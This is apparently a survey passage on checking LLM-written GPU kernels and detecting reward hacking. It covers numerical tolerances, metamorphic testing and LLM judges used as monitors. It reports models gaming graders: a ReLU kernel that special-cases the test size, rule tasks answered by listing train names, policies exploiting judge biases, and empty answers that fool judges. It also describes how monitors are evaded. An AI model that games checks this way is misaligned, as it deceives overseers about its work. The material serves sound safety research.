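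The clearest exploit involved ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. KernelBench's inputs for this task are never negative, so the correct output is identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if the matrix had exactly the test's dimensions, and ran a proper ReLU for any other size. The kernel scored a speedup of 374 times, the highest in the study, but its output on the negated inputs was wrong by as much as 1.0.

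Other failures look like honest mistakes. One normalization kernel computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, a well-known formula that loses accuracy when the two quantities are nearly equal. Its error was below $10^{-4}$ on the original inputs, but 0.236 on the tripled ones and 0.089 on the smallest ones.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues keep the matrix dimensions fixed, because fast GPU kernels legitimately rely on knowing them in advance. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) varies them. One of the buggy softmax kernels in that study mishandles the unused end of a partly filled block. It failed on 13 of 30 randomly chosen shapes but on none of 10 regular ones, because a row of 256 entries leaves no part of a block unused. The hidden tests in KernelBench-Verified would miss a bug like this if the benchmark's own size filled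 every block. Varying only the dimensions would miss the ReLU shortcut, which switches to correct code whenever the dimensions change. A tester who wants to catch both has to run new values at the original size and also test other sizes.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of four transformations is also easy to anticipate. Their later audit with two language models found four exploits that pass under every transformation. The transformations do not fix the softmax task either. Tripling the inputs raises the largest correct output only to about $8\times10^{-6}$, so a matrix of zeros would still pass every version of the test.

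### Moving the threshold

Zhang, Yu and colleagues use a tolerance of $10^{-3}$ for 32-bit numbers, ten times looser than KernelBench's. They estimate the rounding error of a million-term sum at about $1.2\times10^{-4}$, and say that several sums in a row, with functions such as exponentials between them, can raise the total error to nearly $6\times10^{-4}$. A tolerance of $10^{-4}$ would then reject correct kernels.

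They graded the same kernels at both thresholds. These are the results for four of the models on the 100 single-operation tasks, where the speedup is an average over the tasks that the model solved:

| Model | Solved at $10^{-3}$ | Solved at $10^{-4}$ | Speedup at $10^{-3}$ | Speedup at $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
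| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solves the fewest tasks of the four models at the looser threshold but ties for the most at the stricter one. GPT-5.5's kernels go from slower than PyTorch on average to faster, although the kernels themselves haven't changed. The average rises because the stricter threshold mainly removes tasks with long sums, such as layer normalization and softmax, on which the models' kernels tend to be slower than PyTorch. A developer who tightened the tolerance to make the benchmark more trustworthy could therefore make the models' kernels look faster.

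### Deriving the tolerance or fitting it

The correct outputs in the softmax and matrix-vector tasks differ in size by a factor of about 100 billion, so it isn't surprising that one threshold doesn't suit both. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, calculate a tolerance for each operation from the way rounding errors accumulate:

$$\text{atol} \approx 4\,\varepsilon\sqrt{N}\cdot\text{scale}$$

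If the scale is the size of a typical correct output, the formula gives the right verdict on both examples:

| Tolerance | Softmax kernel that returns zeros (typical error $2.5\times10^{-6}$) | Textbook matrix-vector kernel (error 53.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $10^{-4}$ | Allows $10^{-4}$: false accept | Allows 26: false reject |
| Fixed at $10^{-3}$ | Allows $10^{-3}$: false accept | Allows 262: correctly accepted |
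| Derived from rounding error | Allows $8\times10^{-10}$: correctly refused | Allows 128: correctly accepted |

*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that optimize code, applies the same idea more cautiously. It raises the absolute tolerance when the expected rounding error exceeds it but never lowers it, which prevents false rejects but does not tighten a tolerance that is too loose. For most number formats, if the expected rounding error is as large as the relative tolerance, the benchmark labels the case "ungradeable, not incorrect". To measure false accepts, its developers corrupted correct outputs in 17 ways. The tolerance check accepted at most 2.1% of the corrupted outputs in one set of experiments and 7.0% in another. Adding a check on the output as a whole cut the second figure to 3.2%.

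A designer can also fit the tolerance to data. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, runs a kernel known to be correct many times for each operation and number format, and records the largest error in each run. The new tolerance is 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. Many hand-picked tolerances were far too loose. The fitted tolerance was 874 times smaller than the hand-picked one for 16-bit softmax and 2,184 times smaller for 16-bit attention.

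Sarkar then applied the fitted tolerances to seven kernels with planted bugs. Detection rose from 1,805 to 2,034 of 2,467 runs, or from 73.2% to 82.4%. The fitted tolerances also wrongly rejected 20 of 1,882 runs of correct kernels, while the old tolerances had rejected none. Some false rejects are expected because the method ignores the largest 5% of errors when it sets the limit.

The improvement came mostly from softmax. Detection rose from 28% to 66% for one 16-bit version but stayed at 61% for the 32-bit version of the same kernel. The runs that still pass aren't necessarily missed bugs. The partly-filled-block bug has no effect on some shapes, so the output there is correct and no tolerance could or should flag it. According to Sarkar's other study, a bug that shifts every result by a similar proportion, such as a missing factor of 0.5, calls for a tighter tolerance, while a bug that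 depends on shape calls for better inputs. The fitted tolerances come from a single GPU model, though, and bugs planted by researchers may be easier to find than those a policy discovers in training.

Shah and Shrestha object that fitting requires kernels already known to be correct, which a new operation won't have. Their formula works on new operations, but it depends on errors cancelling as expected and on a safety factor of 4 that someone had to choose. *RESOLVE* (2026) rejects tolerances altogether, because whoever chooses one decides which bugs stay visible. It simplifies both programs, tests that each simplified version matches its original bit for bit, and then uses the verified language Kuiper to prove that the simplified programs meet the same algebraic specification. This produces more false rejects, because it refuses optimizations that are only approximately equivalent, even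 if the approximation is good enough in practice.

### Comparisons without a tolerance

The derived formula is only one part of Shah and Shrestha's verifier, which has twelve gates. Seven compare numbers within a tolerance. They test extreme values, unfamiliar sizes, three number formats, long sums, sums built to expose a bad order of addition, the precision of running totals, and gradients (the derivatives used in training). Two others check that the output is on the right device and that the compiled program fits the hardware.

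The other three make exact comparisons. One puts NaN and infinite values at known positions in the input and requires the output to have them exactly where the reference does. Another runs the kernel five times and requires the outputs to be identical byte for byte. The third checks how the kernel handles numbers so small that some hardware rounds them to zero.

Shah and Shrestha ran ten of the gates on 2,638 GPU kernels from a public collection of training examples for kernel-writing models. The other two, the gradient and hardware-limit gates, didn't apply. The collection has no separate record of correctness, so Shah and Shrestha treated a recorded speedup as a sign that the collection's own checks had accepted a kernel. By that measure, all 2,638 had been accepted. They found at least one violation in 62.1% of the kernels, and 1,043 kernels (39.5% of the total) failed a check that involves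 no tolerance.

Most of that figure comes from one gate, which 868 kernels failed. They should have output a NaN or infinity but didn't do so correctly, usually because they returned an ordinary number instead. Without that gate, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%, or 229 kernels. Of these, 126 gave different results on repeated runs, 25 reused memory that belonged to an earlier output, 16 triggered GPU errors and 62 didn't run at all. Some of the 62 may have failed because of the software setup rather than the kernel.

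Shah and Shrestha argue that a kernel should treat NaN and infinity as PyTorch does, even if it wasn't designed to handle them, because each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module. If the module passes a NaN on and the replacement hides it, the replacement has changed the program's behavior. Passing NaNs on also helped them notice two bugs in their own kernels during development, because both bugs produced NaNs.

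The reply works for anyone who wants an exact replacement, and a training designer can reasonably require one. It doesn't show that 39.5% of the kernels are exploits, or even that they would give wrong answers on ordinary data. Many programmers unthinkingly use a maximum function that ignores NaN. The better estimate for defects that hardly anyone would defend is 8.7%.

Shah and Shrestha also compared their verifier with KernelBench's older check, which used a tolerance of $10^{-2}$. The older check passed 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejected, and rejected only 14 that the verifier passed. They argue that a merely stricter checker would disagree in both directions. This seems backwards, since a checker that only adds requirements would disagree in one direction, whether or not its requirements are sensible. Tightening KernelBench's 32-bit tolerance to $10^{-4}$ still left 1,263 kernels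 that KernelBench passed and the verifier rejected, so most of the disagreement comes from differences in what is tested, and less of it from the threshold.

They manually reviewed 31 disputed kernels and judged 16 to be plainly broken, 8 to depend on the choice of tolerance and 7 to be outside the scope of the test. In a second collection, written in CUDA, they found violations in 43 of 213 kernels after setting aside failures related to precision. Of those 43, 37 failed at a new matrix size. Many of the 37 would count as legitimate specialization under the rules of KernelBench-Verified.

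### What no tolerance can express

In *RACER*, Vu and Tan (2026) looked for bugs that had survived in GPU libraries people use. Like Volta, their tool runs programs on symbols and compares the resulting formulas. With it, they found 82 bugs in 23 libraries. They judged that ideal numerical testing could find only 47 of them, even with a trusted reference, a setup in which each bug can occur, and enough time to try every possible input. Existing tests had already missed most of these bugs, so the figure doesn't estimate what share of bugs in general numerical tests would catch.

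Six of the remaining 35 have errors smaller than the tolerance. One normalization kernel stores $r = 1/\sqrt{v + c}$, where $v$ is the variance and $c$ a small constant, and later recovers $v$ from $r$. The correct formula is $1/r^2 - c$, but the kernel computes $1/r^2 + c$, so its answer is always too large by $2c$. With $c = 10^{-5}$, a common choice, the error is $2\times10^{-5}$, and a tester with a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ could try every possible input without finding it. A tighter tolerance might expose this bug but could also reject correct kernels with equally large rounding errors. Vu and Tan's tool avoids this tradeoff by using exact real numbers, as Volta does.

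For the other 29 bugs, the size of the tolerance hardly matters. Eleven depended on conditions that the tests didn't vary, such as what an earlier program had left in memory. Thirteen were reads or writes outside the memory the kernel was supposed to use. In one case, a kernel produced 64 correct outputs and then overwrote the next 4,032 positions, which a test of the 64 outputs doesn't check. Four were data races, and one changed unused padding.

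Defects of this kind can also earn a reward. Shah and Shrestha found a matrix multiplication kernel that wrote every result to the same memory. Each result can be correct when a test reads it, but the next call overwrites it, so a program that still needs the first result gets the second instead. They attribute the kernel's recorded speedup of 4.04 times to this reuse of memory.

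## Checking relations between runs: metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing doesn't need a trusted reference program, as most numerical tests do. The tester runs a program on one input, changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, runs the program again and compares the two answers.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. If the program returns a path of length 34 from C to A, it's hard to tell whether a shorter one exists. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest path from A to C must also have length 34. The tester can also pick a point B on the returned path and check that the shortest distances from C to B and from B to A add up to 34. Chen and colleagues planted a common bug in such a program, and both checks exposed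 it.

The method can find a bug even when the program's answer is correct. Another of their programs solves systems of linear equations. It correctly solves one set of three equations, so substituting the solution back into them reveals no error. But it fails to solve the same set when the second and third equations are swapped, which shouldn't matter.

### The definition, and two examples

Let $f$ be the function that a program $P$ should compute. In the simplest case, a metamorphic relation links a source input $x$ to a follow-up input $x'$:

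$$\forall x, x':\quad R_{\text{in}}(x, x')\ \Rightarrow\ R_{\text{out}}(f(x), f(x'))$$

$R_{\text{in}}$ describes how the input changes, and $R_{\text{out}}$ describes how the two answers must be related. The tester checks whether $R_{\text{out}}$ also holds for $P(x)$ and $P(x')$. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general definition that allows several source inputs and lets the follow-up inputs depend on earlier outputs, as the choice of B does.

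Suppose a program should compute the sine of an angle in degrees, but its author forgot to convert degrees to radians. For 36 it returns −0.992 instead of 0.588. The program still satisfies the relation that the sine of −36° is the negative of the sine of 36°, because it returns +0.992 for −36. A second relation, that adding a full turn of 360° leaves the sine unchanged, exposes the error, since the program returns 0.159 for 396. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing trained policies, makes the general point that metamorphic relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

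Softmax has several relations of this kind. Adding a constant to every entry of a row should leave the output unchanged, so (101, 102, 103) should give the same result as (1, 2, 3). Permuting the row should permute the output in the same way. A GPU kernel that writes only zeros satisfies both relations. To catch it, the tester must also check that each output row sums to 1, which involves only a single run. A kernel that writes $1/N$ in every position of a row of length $N$ passes all three checks, but it fails another relation, which is that raising one entry by $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) must double the odds $y/(1-y)$ of the corresponding output $y$.

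| Faulty softmax | Add a constant | Permute the row | Row sums to 1 | Raise one entry by ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes zeros | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Writes $1/N$ everywhere | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Handles blocks of 1,024 entries separately | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Stores each value one place too far right | Passes | Fails | Passes, nearly | Fails |
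| Never subtracts the row's maximum | Fails if the constant is large | Passes | Passes | Passes |

No single column catches all five faults. The table also assumes that outputs are compared with a tight tolerance. On KernelBench's softmax task, permuting the row changes the block-by-block kernel's outputs by about 1%, or roughly $10^{-5}$, which a test with an absolute tolerance of $10^{-4}$ would miss. Metamorphic testing needs no reference, but comparing rounded numbers still requires choosing a tolerance.

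The choice of relation matters just as much for the ReLU shortcut that returned its input unchanged. Tripling the input triples the output of both a true ReLU and the shortcut, so that relation can't distinguish them. A better relation is $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$. For an entry of 0.5, the correct program gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, while the shortcut gives 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

### Renaming the trains

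*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used a metamorphic relation to catch reward exploitation in language models. Its tasks describe trains and the cars each one pulls, and label every train eastbound or westbound. The model must find a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Many different rules can be right, so a common way to grade a rule is to check that it marks every eastbound train, and no westbound train, as eastbound.

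A model can pass that check by listing the eastbound trains by name. The list gets every label right, but it doesn't do the task, because the prompt explicitly asks for the underlying pattern.

Helff and colleagues' method, Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, grades the same answer twice, first on the original task and then on a copy in which every train and car has a new name but the same color, length and other attributes. A rule about red cars works on both versions, but a list of names fails on the copy because the names no longer refer to anything. The method counts an answer that passes the first check and fails the second as a shortcut. It doesn't require a second answer or access to the model's reasoning, and it needs no tolerance because the labels are exact.

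The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, with 250 in each. These are the results for seven of the 16 model settings, where "solved" means that the answer also passed after renaming:

| Model | Hard tasks solved | Shortcuts on hard tasks | Shortcuts on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
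| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

With the label check alone, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% on the hard tasks, well above GPT-5's 50%. Over 90% of the shortcuts came from the two harder tiers, which suggests that models resort to lists when they can't find the rule. Some lists were hard to spot, such as one that GPT-5 wrote in the form of a general rule whose conditions named particular cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may lead models to conceal shortcuts, though they acknowledge that their test can't show whether a model planned one.

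They also conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. None of the eight models in the comparison group produced any, but neither did three of the eight settings in the trained group, and nano alone accounts for almost three quarters of the total. The researchers also only presume which training method OpenAI used for its models. The two OLMo models make a cleaner comparison because OLMo-3.1 had the same training as OLMo-3 but more of it. OLMo-3 produced no shortcuts and OLMo-3.1 produced 13.

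A training experiment provides the best evidence that the checker causes the behavior. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker that set the reward. When the label check set the reward, the rewards from both checks rose together until about step 250. The label reward then kept climbing while the score on renamed tasks leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. When the renamed check set the reward, the gap stayed close to zero.

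This result comes from one pair of runs on one small model and one kind of puzzle. The gap measures only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could instead list each eastbound train by a full description of its cars. Renaming doesn't change the descriptions, so this list would pass both checks unless a westbound train fits one of the descriptions. Testing on new trains labeled by the same hidden rule would probably expose this shortcut.

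### Testing the evaluator

A tester can also apply metamorphic relations to the program that gives the score. If two answers say the same thing in different layouts, a learned judge should rate them about equally. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make five versions of an answer with a different layout, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and five with the same layout but different content. Let $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ be the average drop in the judge's score when the layout changes, and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ the average drop when the content changes. They then compute

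$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and flag the answer if $G$ exceeds about 0.6. In one example, the judge gave a clear summary 8.1 out of 10 and human raters gave it 7.9. The drops were 0.08 for layout and 0.15 for content, so $G$ is 0.35 and the summary passes. A repetitive answer full of headers and bullet points got 8.2 from the judge but 5.1 from the human raters. Its drops were 0.31 and −0.12, which gives a $G$ of 1.6.

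Akter and colleagues state that $G$ always lies between 0 and 1, but this example shows that it falls outside that range when changing the content raises the score. If the content figure had been −0.40, $G$ would have been negative and the answer would have passed. Some of the content changes also extract the key information, which can alter an answer's quality, while others only paraphrase the answer. A judge that reacts to a paraphrase is reacting to wording, so part of $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ measures the same weakness as $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$.

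The test works reasonably well on the exploits it targets and badly on others. It caught 76.4% of answers that gained their score through layout, but only 14.2% of confident fabrications, 11.7% of answers that flattered the user's opinion and 18.3% of answers with invented citations. The test misses many false claims because the judge still scores them as true when they are reformatted as bullet points.

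Relations can also help repair an evaluator. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies models that score a robot's movements against a written instruction. Paraphrasing the instruction should not change the score, but it often does. Training one such model to give consistent scores across paraphrases made it more consistent and more accurate.

### How many relations are enough

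Fu and colleagues propose a measure of how thoroughly a set of relations tests a program. Let $E$ be the list of things the tests should reach, such as every statement in the code. For each item $r$, let $m_r$ be the largest number of different relations that the tester applies to any single input that reaches it. The measure is

$$C_k = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{r \in E} \min\left(1, \frac{m_r}{k}\right)$$

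The score equals 1 when every item is reached by some input that undergoes at least $k$ relations. A softmax kernel might have special code for a partly filled last block. If a 256-entry row filled its blocks exactly, permuting it a thousand times wouldn't raise the score for that code, because the row never reaches it.

They tried the measure on seven programs with 3,229 planted faults. Checking more relations per input caught more faults, but the gains soon shrank. Two relations were enough with the most thorough method of choosing inputs, and three with the other four methods. They also found a real bug in a program that researchers had long used as a test subject. The program mishandled text with a missing closing quotation mark.

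Like other results from planted faults, these are weaker evidence about exploits that a policy finds in training. Testing two well-chosen relations won't detect an exploit that happens to satisfy both.

Planted faults can also show which inputs a tester needs. In *KernelMutate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) made 1,646 small changes to GPU programs and recorded which test conditions exposed them. They used comparisons with a reference, but a tester could grade a set of relations the same way. Of 838 generated programs, 548 passed tests on five random inputs, but a broader set of tests found failures at ordinary 32-bit precision in 136 of those. Li and colleagues give the example of a ReLU that overwrites its own input. Like the ReLU shortcut, this fault shows up only on negative values.

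### Violations that aren't bugs

A relation can also fail on a correct program. In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) tested a simple calculator on 100 random pairs of digits. One of their relations required the result to increase when both inputs are multiplied by a constant greater than 1. It failed for 1% of the pairs under addition, when both digits were 0, and for 11% under multiplication, when either digit was 0. The calculator was right in every case, so the relation needed an exception for zeros.

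Duque-Torres and colleagues search the logs for patterns that separate such exceptions from real faults. A person first checks for obvious faults, and the researchers then assume that any relation that fails on every input doesn't apply to the function. This assumption is sensible for testing a calculator but risky in a training gate, where an exploit that always breaks a relation could cause that relation to be dropped.

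The softmax relations have exceptions too. Near 10,000, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.001 apart. Adding 10,000 to entries between 0 and 1 therefore rounds away most of their digits, so even a perfect kernel will give slightly different outputs. With a tight tolerance, the gate would falsely reject that kernel.

Designers can screen relations before using them. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) does this for models that imitate physics simulations. It accepts the relation that renumbering the points of a mesh should only renumber the outputs. It accepts mirror symmetry only conditionally, because the boundaries must be mirrored too. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) solves both the original and the changed problem with a trusted solver, and uses the pair only if the solver's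 answers satisfy the relation. The solver check should prevent many false rejects, but it brings back the need for a reference.

### Whether a policy can learn to satisfy the relation

A policy rewarded only for consistency can be consistently wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when a model is rewarded for agreeing with the most common answer among its own samples, training drives the probability of that answer toward 1, whether or not it is correct. The softmax kernel that writes zeros exploits the same weakness, because a constant output satisfies any relation that only requires two outputs to match.

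Adding a consistency penalty to an ordinary training objective can cause a similar problem. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model's error rates in two settings, one with reliable grading and one with less reliable grading. Suppose the rates are 0.1 and 0.5, and the objective is to minimize their average plus ten times their variance. The total is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. If the model gets worse in the reliable setting, so that the rates are 0.2 and 0.5, the total falls to 0.35 + 0.225 = 0.575, so training would favor the change. The proposed fix treats the reliable setting as a fixed anchor, so the penalty can only pull the other setting toward it.

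Akter and colleagues tested deliberate evasion by giving models a description of their stress test and training them to keep exploiting the judge while staying stable under layout changes. The test still caught most exploits, but the share caught fell from 78.6% to 68.7% as the models learned to avoid it, and the rate of false rejects rose from 5.1% to 12.3%.

A policy gains less from learning the relation when it can't predict the follow-up input. Even if it can predict that the trains will be renamed, it can't list names it hasn't seen, so it has to find the rule or a shortcut that still works after renaming. The number of such shortcuts depends on the task. For softmax, requiring each row to sum to 1 and the ratio of any two outputs, $y_i/y_j$, to equal $e^{x_i - x_j}$ rules them out in principle, because only softmax meets both conditions on every input. Few tasks have relations that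 fully determine the correct output, and even for softmax, a tester can check only finitely many rows.

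## Learned judges: what they can see and how they are fooled

A submission that calls PyTorch's own softmax on its matrix can pass every numerical test and satisfy every metamorphic relation, but a learned judge that reads the code can detect that the submission contains no new GPU kernel.

### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest judge used in training compares a response with an answer key. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write it as a function

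$$J(q, a^*, o) \rightarrow \{\text{yes}, \text{no}\}$$

where $q$ is the question, $a^*$ the reference answer and $o$ the policy's response. A yes pays a reward of 1 and a no pays 0. Judges that look for exploits usually need more material. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) defines a monitor that reads the full record of an agent's actions, and optionally the task and the program that scores it. Some judges return a suspicion score instead of a verdict, so the designer has to choose the score at which a submission fails.

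The main advantage of a learned judge is that nobody has to describe the exploit in advance. A judge that reads the ReLU shortcut can detect that the code treats one matrix size differently and that the test uses that size. It can also compare what an agent did with what the user wanted. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a time limit instead of making slow code faster. A test that only checks for a timeout would pass this change.

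Judges can also find skipped work in mathematics. A program that checks only the final answer accepts any solution that gets it right, even if the steps don't lead to that answer. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro detected such solutions with an F1 score of 0.90 against expert reviewers. F1 is high only if a judge catches most of the faulty solutions and most of the solutions it flags are faulty.

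But a judge can only use the evidence it is shown. *BenchShield* (2026) sorts this evidence by what it can establish. The transcript shows what the agent tried, and the grader's source code shows which attempts could affect the score. The outcome record shows whether an attempt reached the reward, and the configuration shows whether the environment made an exploit possible. A judge that saw only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36.4% of the time. It missed 65% of the exploits (false accepts) and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs (false rejects). Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the transcripts seem to have misled the judge.

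### How much the policy's reasoning helps

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some mention the exploit there. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) measures how much a judge depends on that reasoning. GPT-5.4 gave suspicion scores to three versions of each exploiting run, and the researchers compared these with its scores for 2,352 honest runs. AUROC, a common measure of such scores, is the chance that a random exploiting run scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

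| What the judge read | AUROC | Exploits caught if 5% of honest runs are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of the exploit, and actions | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUROC barely changes, but the share of exploits caught falls by almost half. The last column matters more for a training gate, which must reject few honest submissions. Honest runs have the same average score in all three comparisons, which suggests that they kept their commentary in each one. A gate that removed the commentary from every run might therefore do somewhat better or worse than 44%.

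*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) argues that judges pay attention to the wrong parts of a run. Its small trained classifier nearly matched a language model's AUROC on the rewritten runs (0.947 against 0.951). With both at a 5% rate of false rejects, the classifier caught 83% of the exploits and the language model caught 71%. The classifier also cost roughly a ten-thousandth as much per run. But it had trained on runs from the same collection, and such training doesn't always help on other collections. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge on five collections of runs and tested it on a sixth, leaving out each of the six in turn. Training improved AUROC on five of the left-out collections but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.73 on the other.

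They also found that the effect of showing the reasoning depends on the judge. Removing the reasoning raised the AUROC of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.779 to 0.849, lowered the stronger Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950, and left GPT-5 Nano's at 0.816. When the judges saw only the reasoning, all three scored between 0.59 and 0.66. Most of the evidence these judges use appears to be in the actions and the final work.

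### Reading one run, several runs or a whole training log

Quan and colleagues combined eleven public collections and tested six inexpensive language models on 5,021 items from six of them. Five of the models covered every collection:

| Judge | AUROC | Honest runs flagged | Accuracy on long tool-use records | Accuracy on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
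| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four stronger judges are 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on records of agents using tools over many turns, mainly because they miss more exploits there. GPT-5 Nano is the weakest judge overall but the most accurate on these records, probably because it flags so many items of every kind. Quan and colleagues warn that the two groups of items also differ in their tasks, their exploits and how people labeled them, so length and tool use may not explain the whole gap. The four stronger judges' accuracy also varies with the type of exploit, from at least 98% on items where the model might have rewritten the grading code to between 54% and 72% on the items about interference with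 the test environment, of which there were at most 43.

One of the two tool-use collections is TRACE, which Deshpande and colleagues built to be difficult. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the runs, and three software engineers checked them. The final set has 268 exploiting runs and 249 honest ones, with an average of 26 turns. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one run at a time and 63% when given several together.

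Deshpande and colleagues describe the second figure as the share of exploits detected, but they define it as the average of two F1 scores, one for exploiting runs and one for honest runs. On the full set, flipping a coin would score about 50%, and never flagging anything would score about 33%. The judges' low scores on single runs therefore reflect extreme caution about flagging. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, never flagged an honest run but missed most of the exploits. Quan and colleagues' cheaper judges were right on 76% to 83% of the tool-use records, which include TRACE. Accuracy is a different measure, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the prompt's instructions explain part of the low scores.

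The improvement from comparing runs is more convincing, because it appeared in every model tested. Judges shown five runs instead of one scored about 35% higher at naming the type of exploit, but increasing the number to ten added little. Judges also did better when most of the runs in the batch were honest. They could therefore do worse during training, where a successful exploit spreads until few honest runs remain for comparison.

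The judges had much more trouble naming exploits of meaning than exploits of form. When an agent had edited a test or hard-coded its expected outputs, the judges named the right category with scores between 0.6 and 0.95. For leaked information, misuse of tools or manipulation of style, they scored between 0 and 0.4, although people did well on both kinds of exploit. These scores cover only exploits that a judge had already flagged, so they measure how well it understood an exploit more than how often it noticed one. Some categories are also subjective. In repeated runs, the same model's labels matched only 57% of the time for manipulation at run time and 70% for manipulation of style.

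Deshpande and colleagues then read a sample of each judge's explanations to find out why it had missed exploits. Judges often cleared a run because the user in it had accepted the work, or because the agent had admitted a weakness in its code. They also tended to describe fake solutions as merely poor engineering. A policy controls its own explanations, so it could learn to produce reassuring ones. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that judges used in training miss more exploits when the code comes with explanations or innocent-looking comments. Any single feature may have little effect, however. The correlation between a printed success message and the judge's accuracy was only −0.035.

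A training log offers far more to compare than a batch of ten runs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested an auditing agent on such logs. In rubric-based training, a judge scores open-ended answers against written criteria, so nobody can easily tell whether a rising score means better answers. To get around this, they planted a known flaw in the judge:

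$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the combined score, while the researchers also track the clean score and can see when the two diverge. The clean score still comes from a language model, so it only approximates quality.

The policy exploited the planted flaw in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. This could seriously harm performance. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted flaw and 36.1 after training with a judge that favored self-praise.

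The auditing agent received the prompts, answers, criteria and combined scores, but not the clean scores or the planted feature. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the shortcut was, measured how common it had become and narrowed down the step at which it began to spread quickly. Its best version was off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 269 steps with its best Claude model. Two simpler monitors that read each step separately missed the exploitation entirely in three of the six runs.

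Most of the agent's error came from one run in which the shortcut spread so gradually that the researchers' own estimates of its start range from step 301 to step 443. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. Each run also had only one planted flaw, while ordinary judges have several that are harder to separate.

### Answers with nothing in them

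Zhao and colleagues discovered a much cruder weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just a generic phrase introducing a solution, with no solution after it. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding these responses even though it had been given the correct answer.

They then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses that answer nothing, such as a blank space, a single punctuation mark or a generic opening phrase. Some of the results are below, next to each judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement and is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

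| Judge | False accepts, average | False accepts, worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
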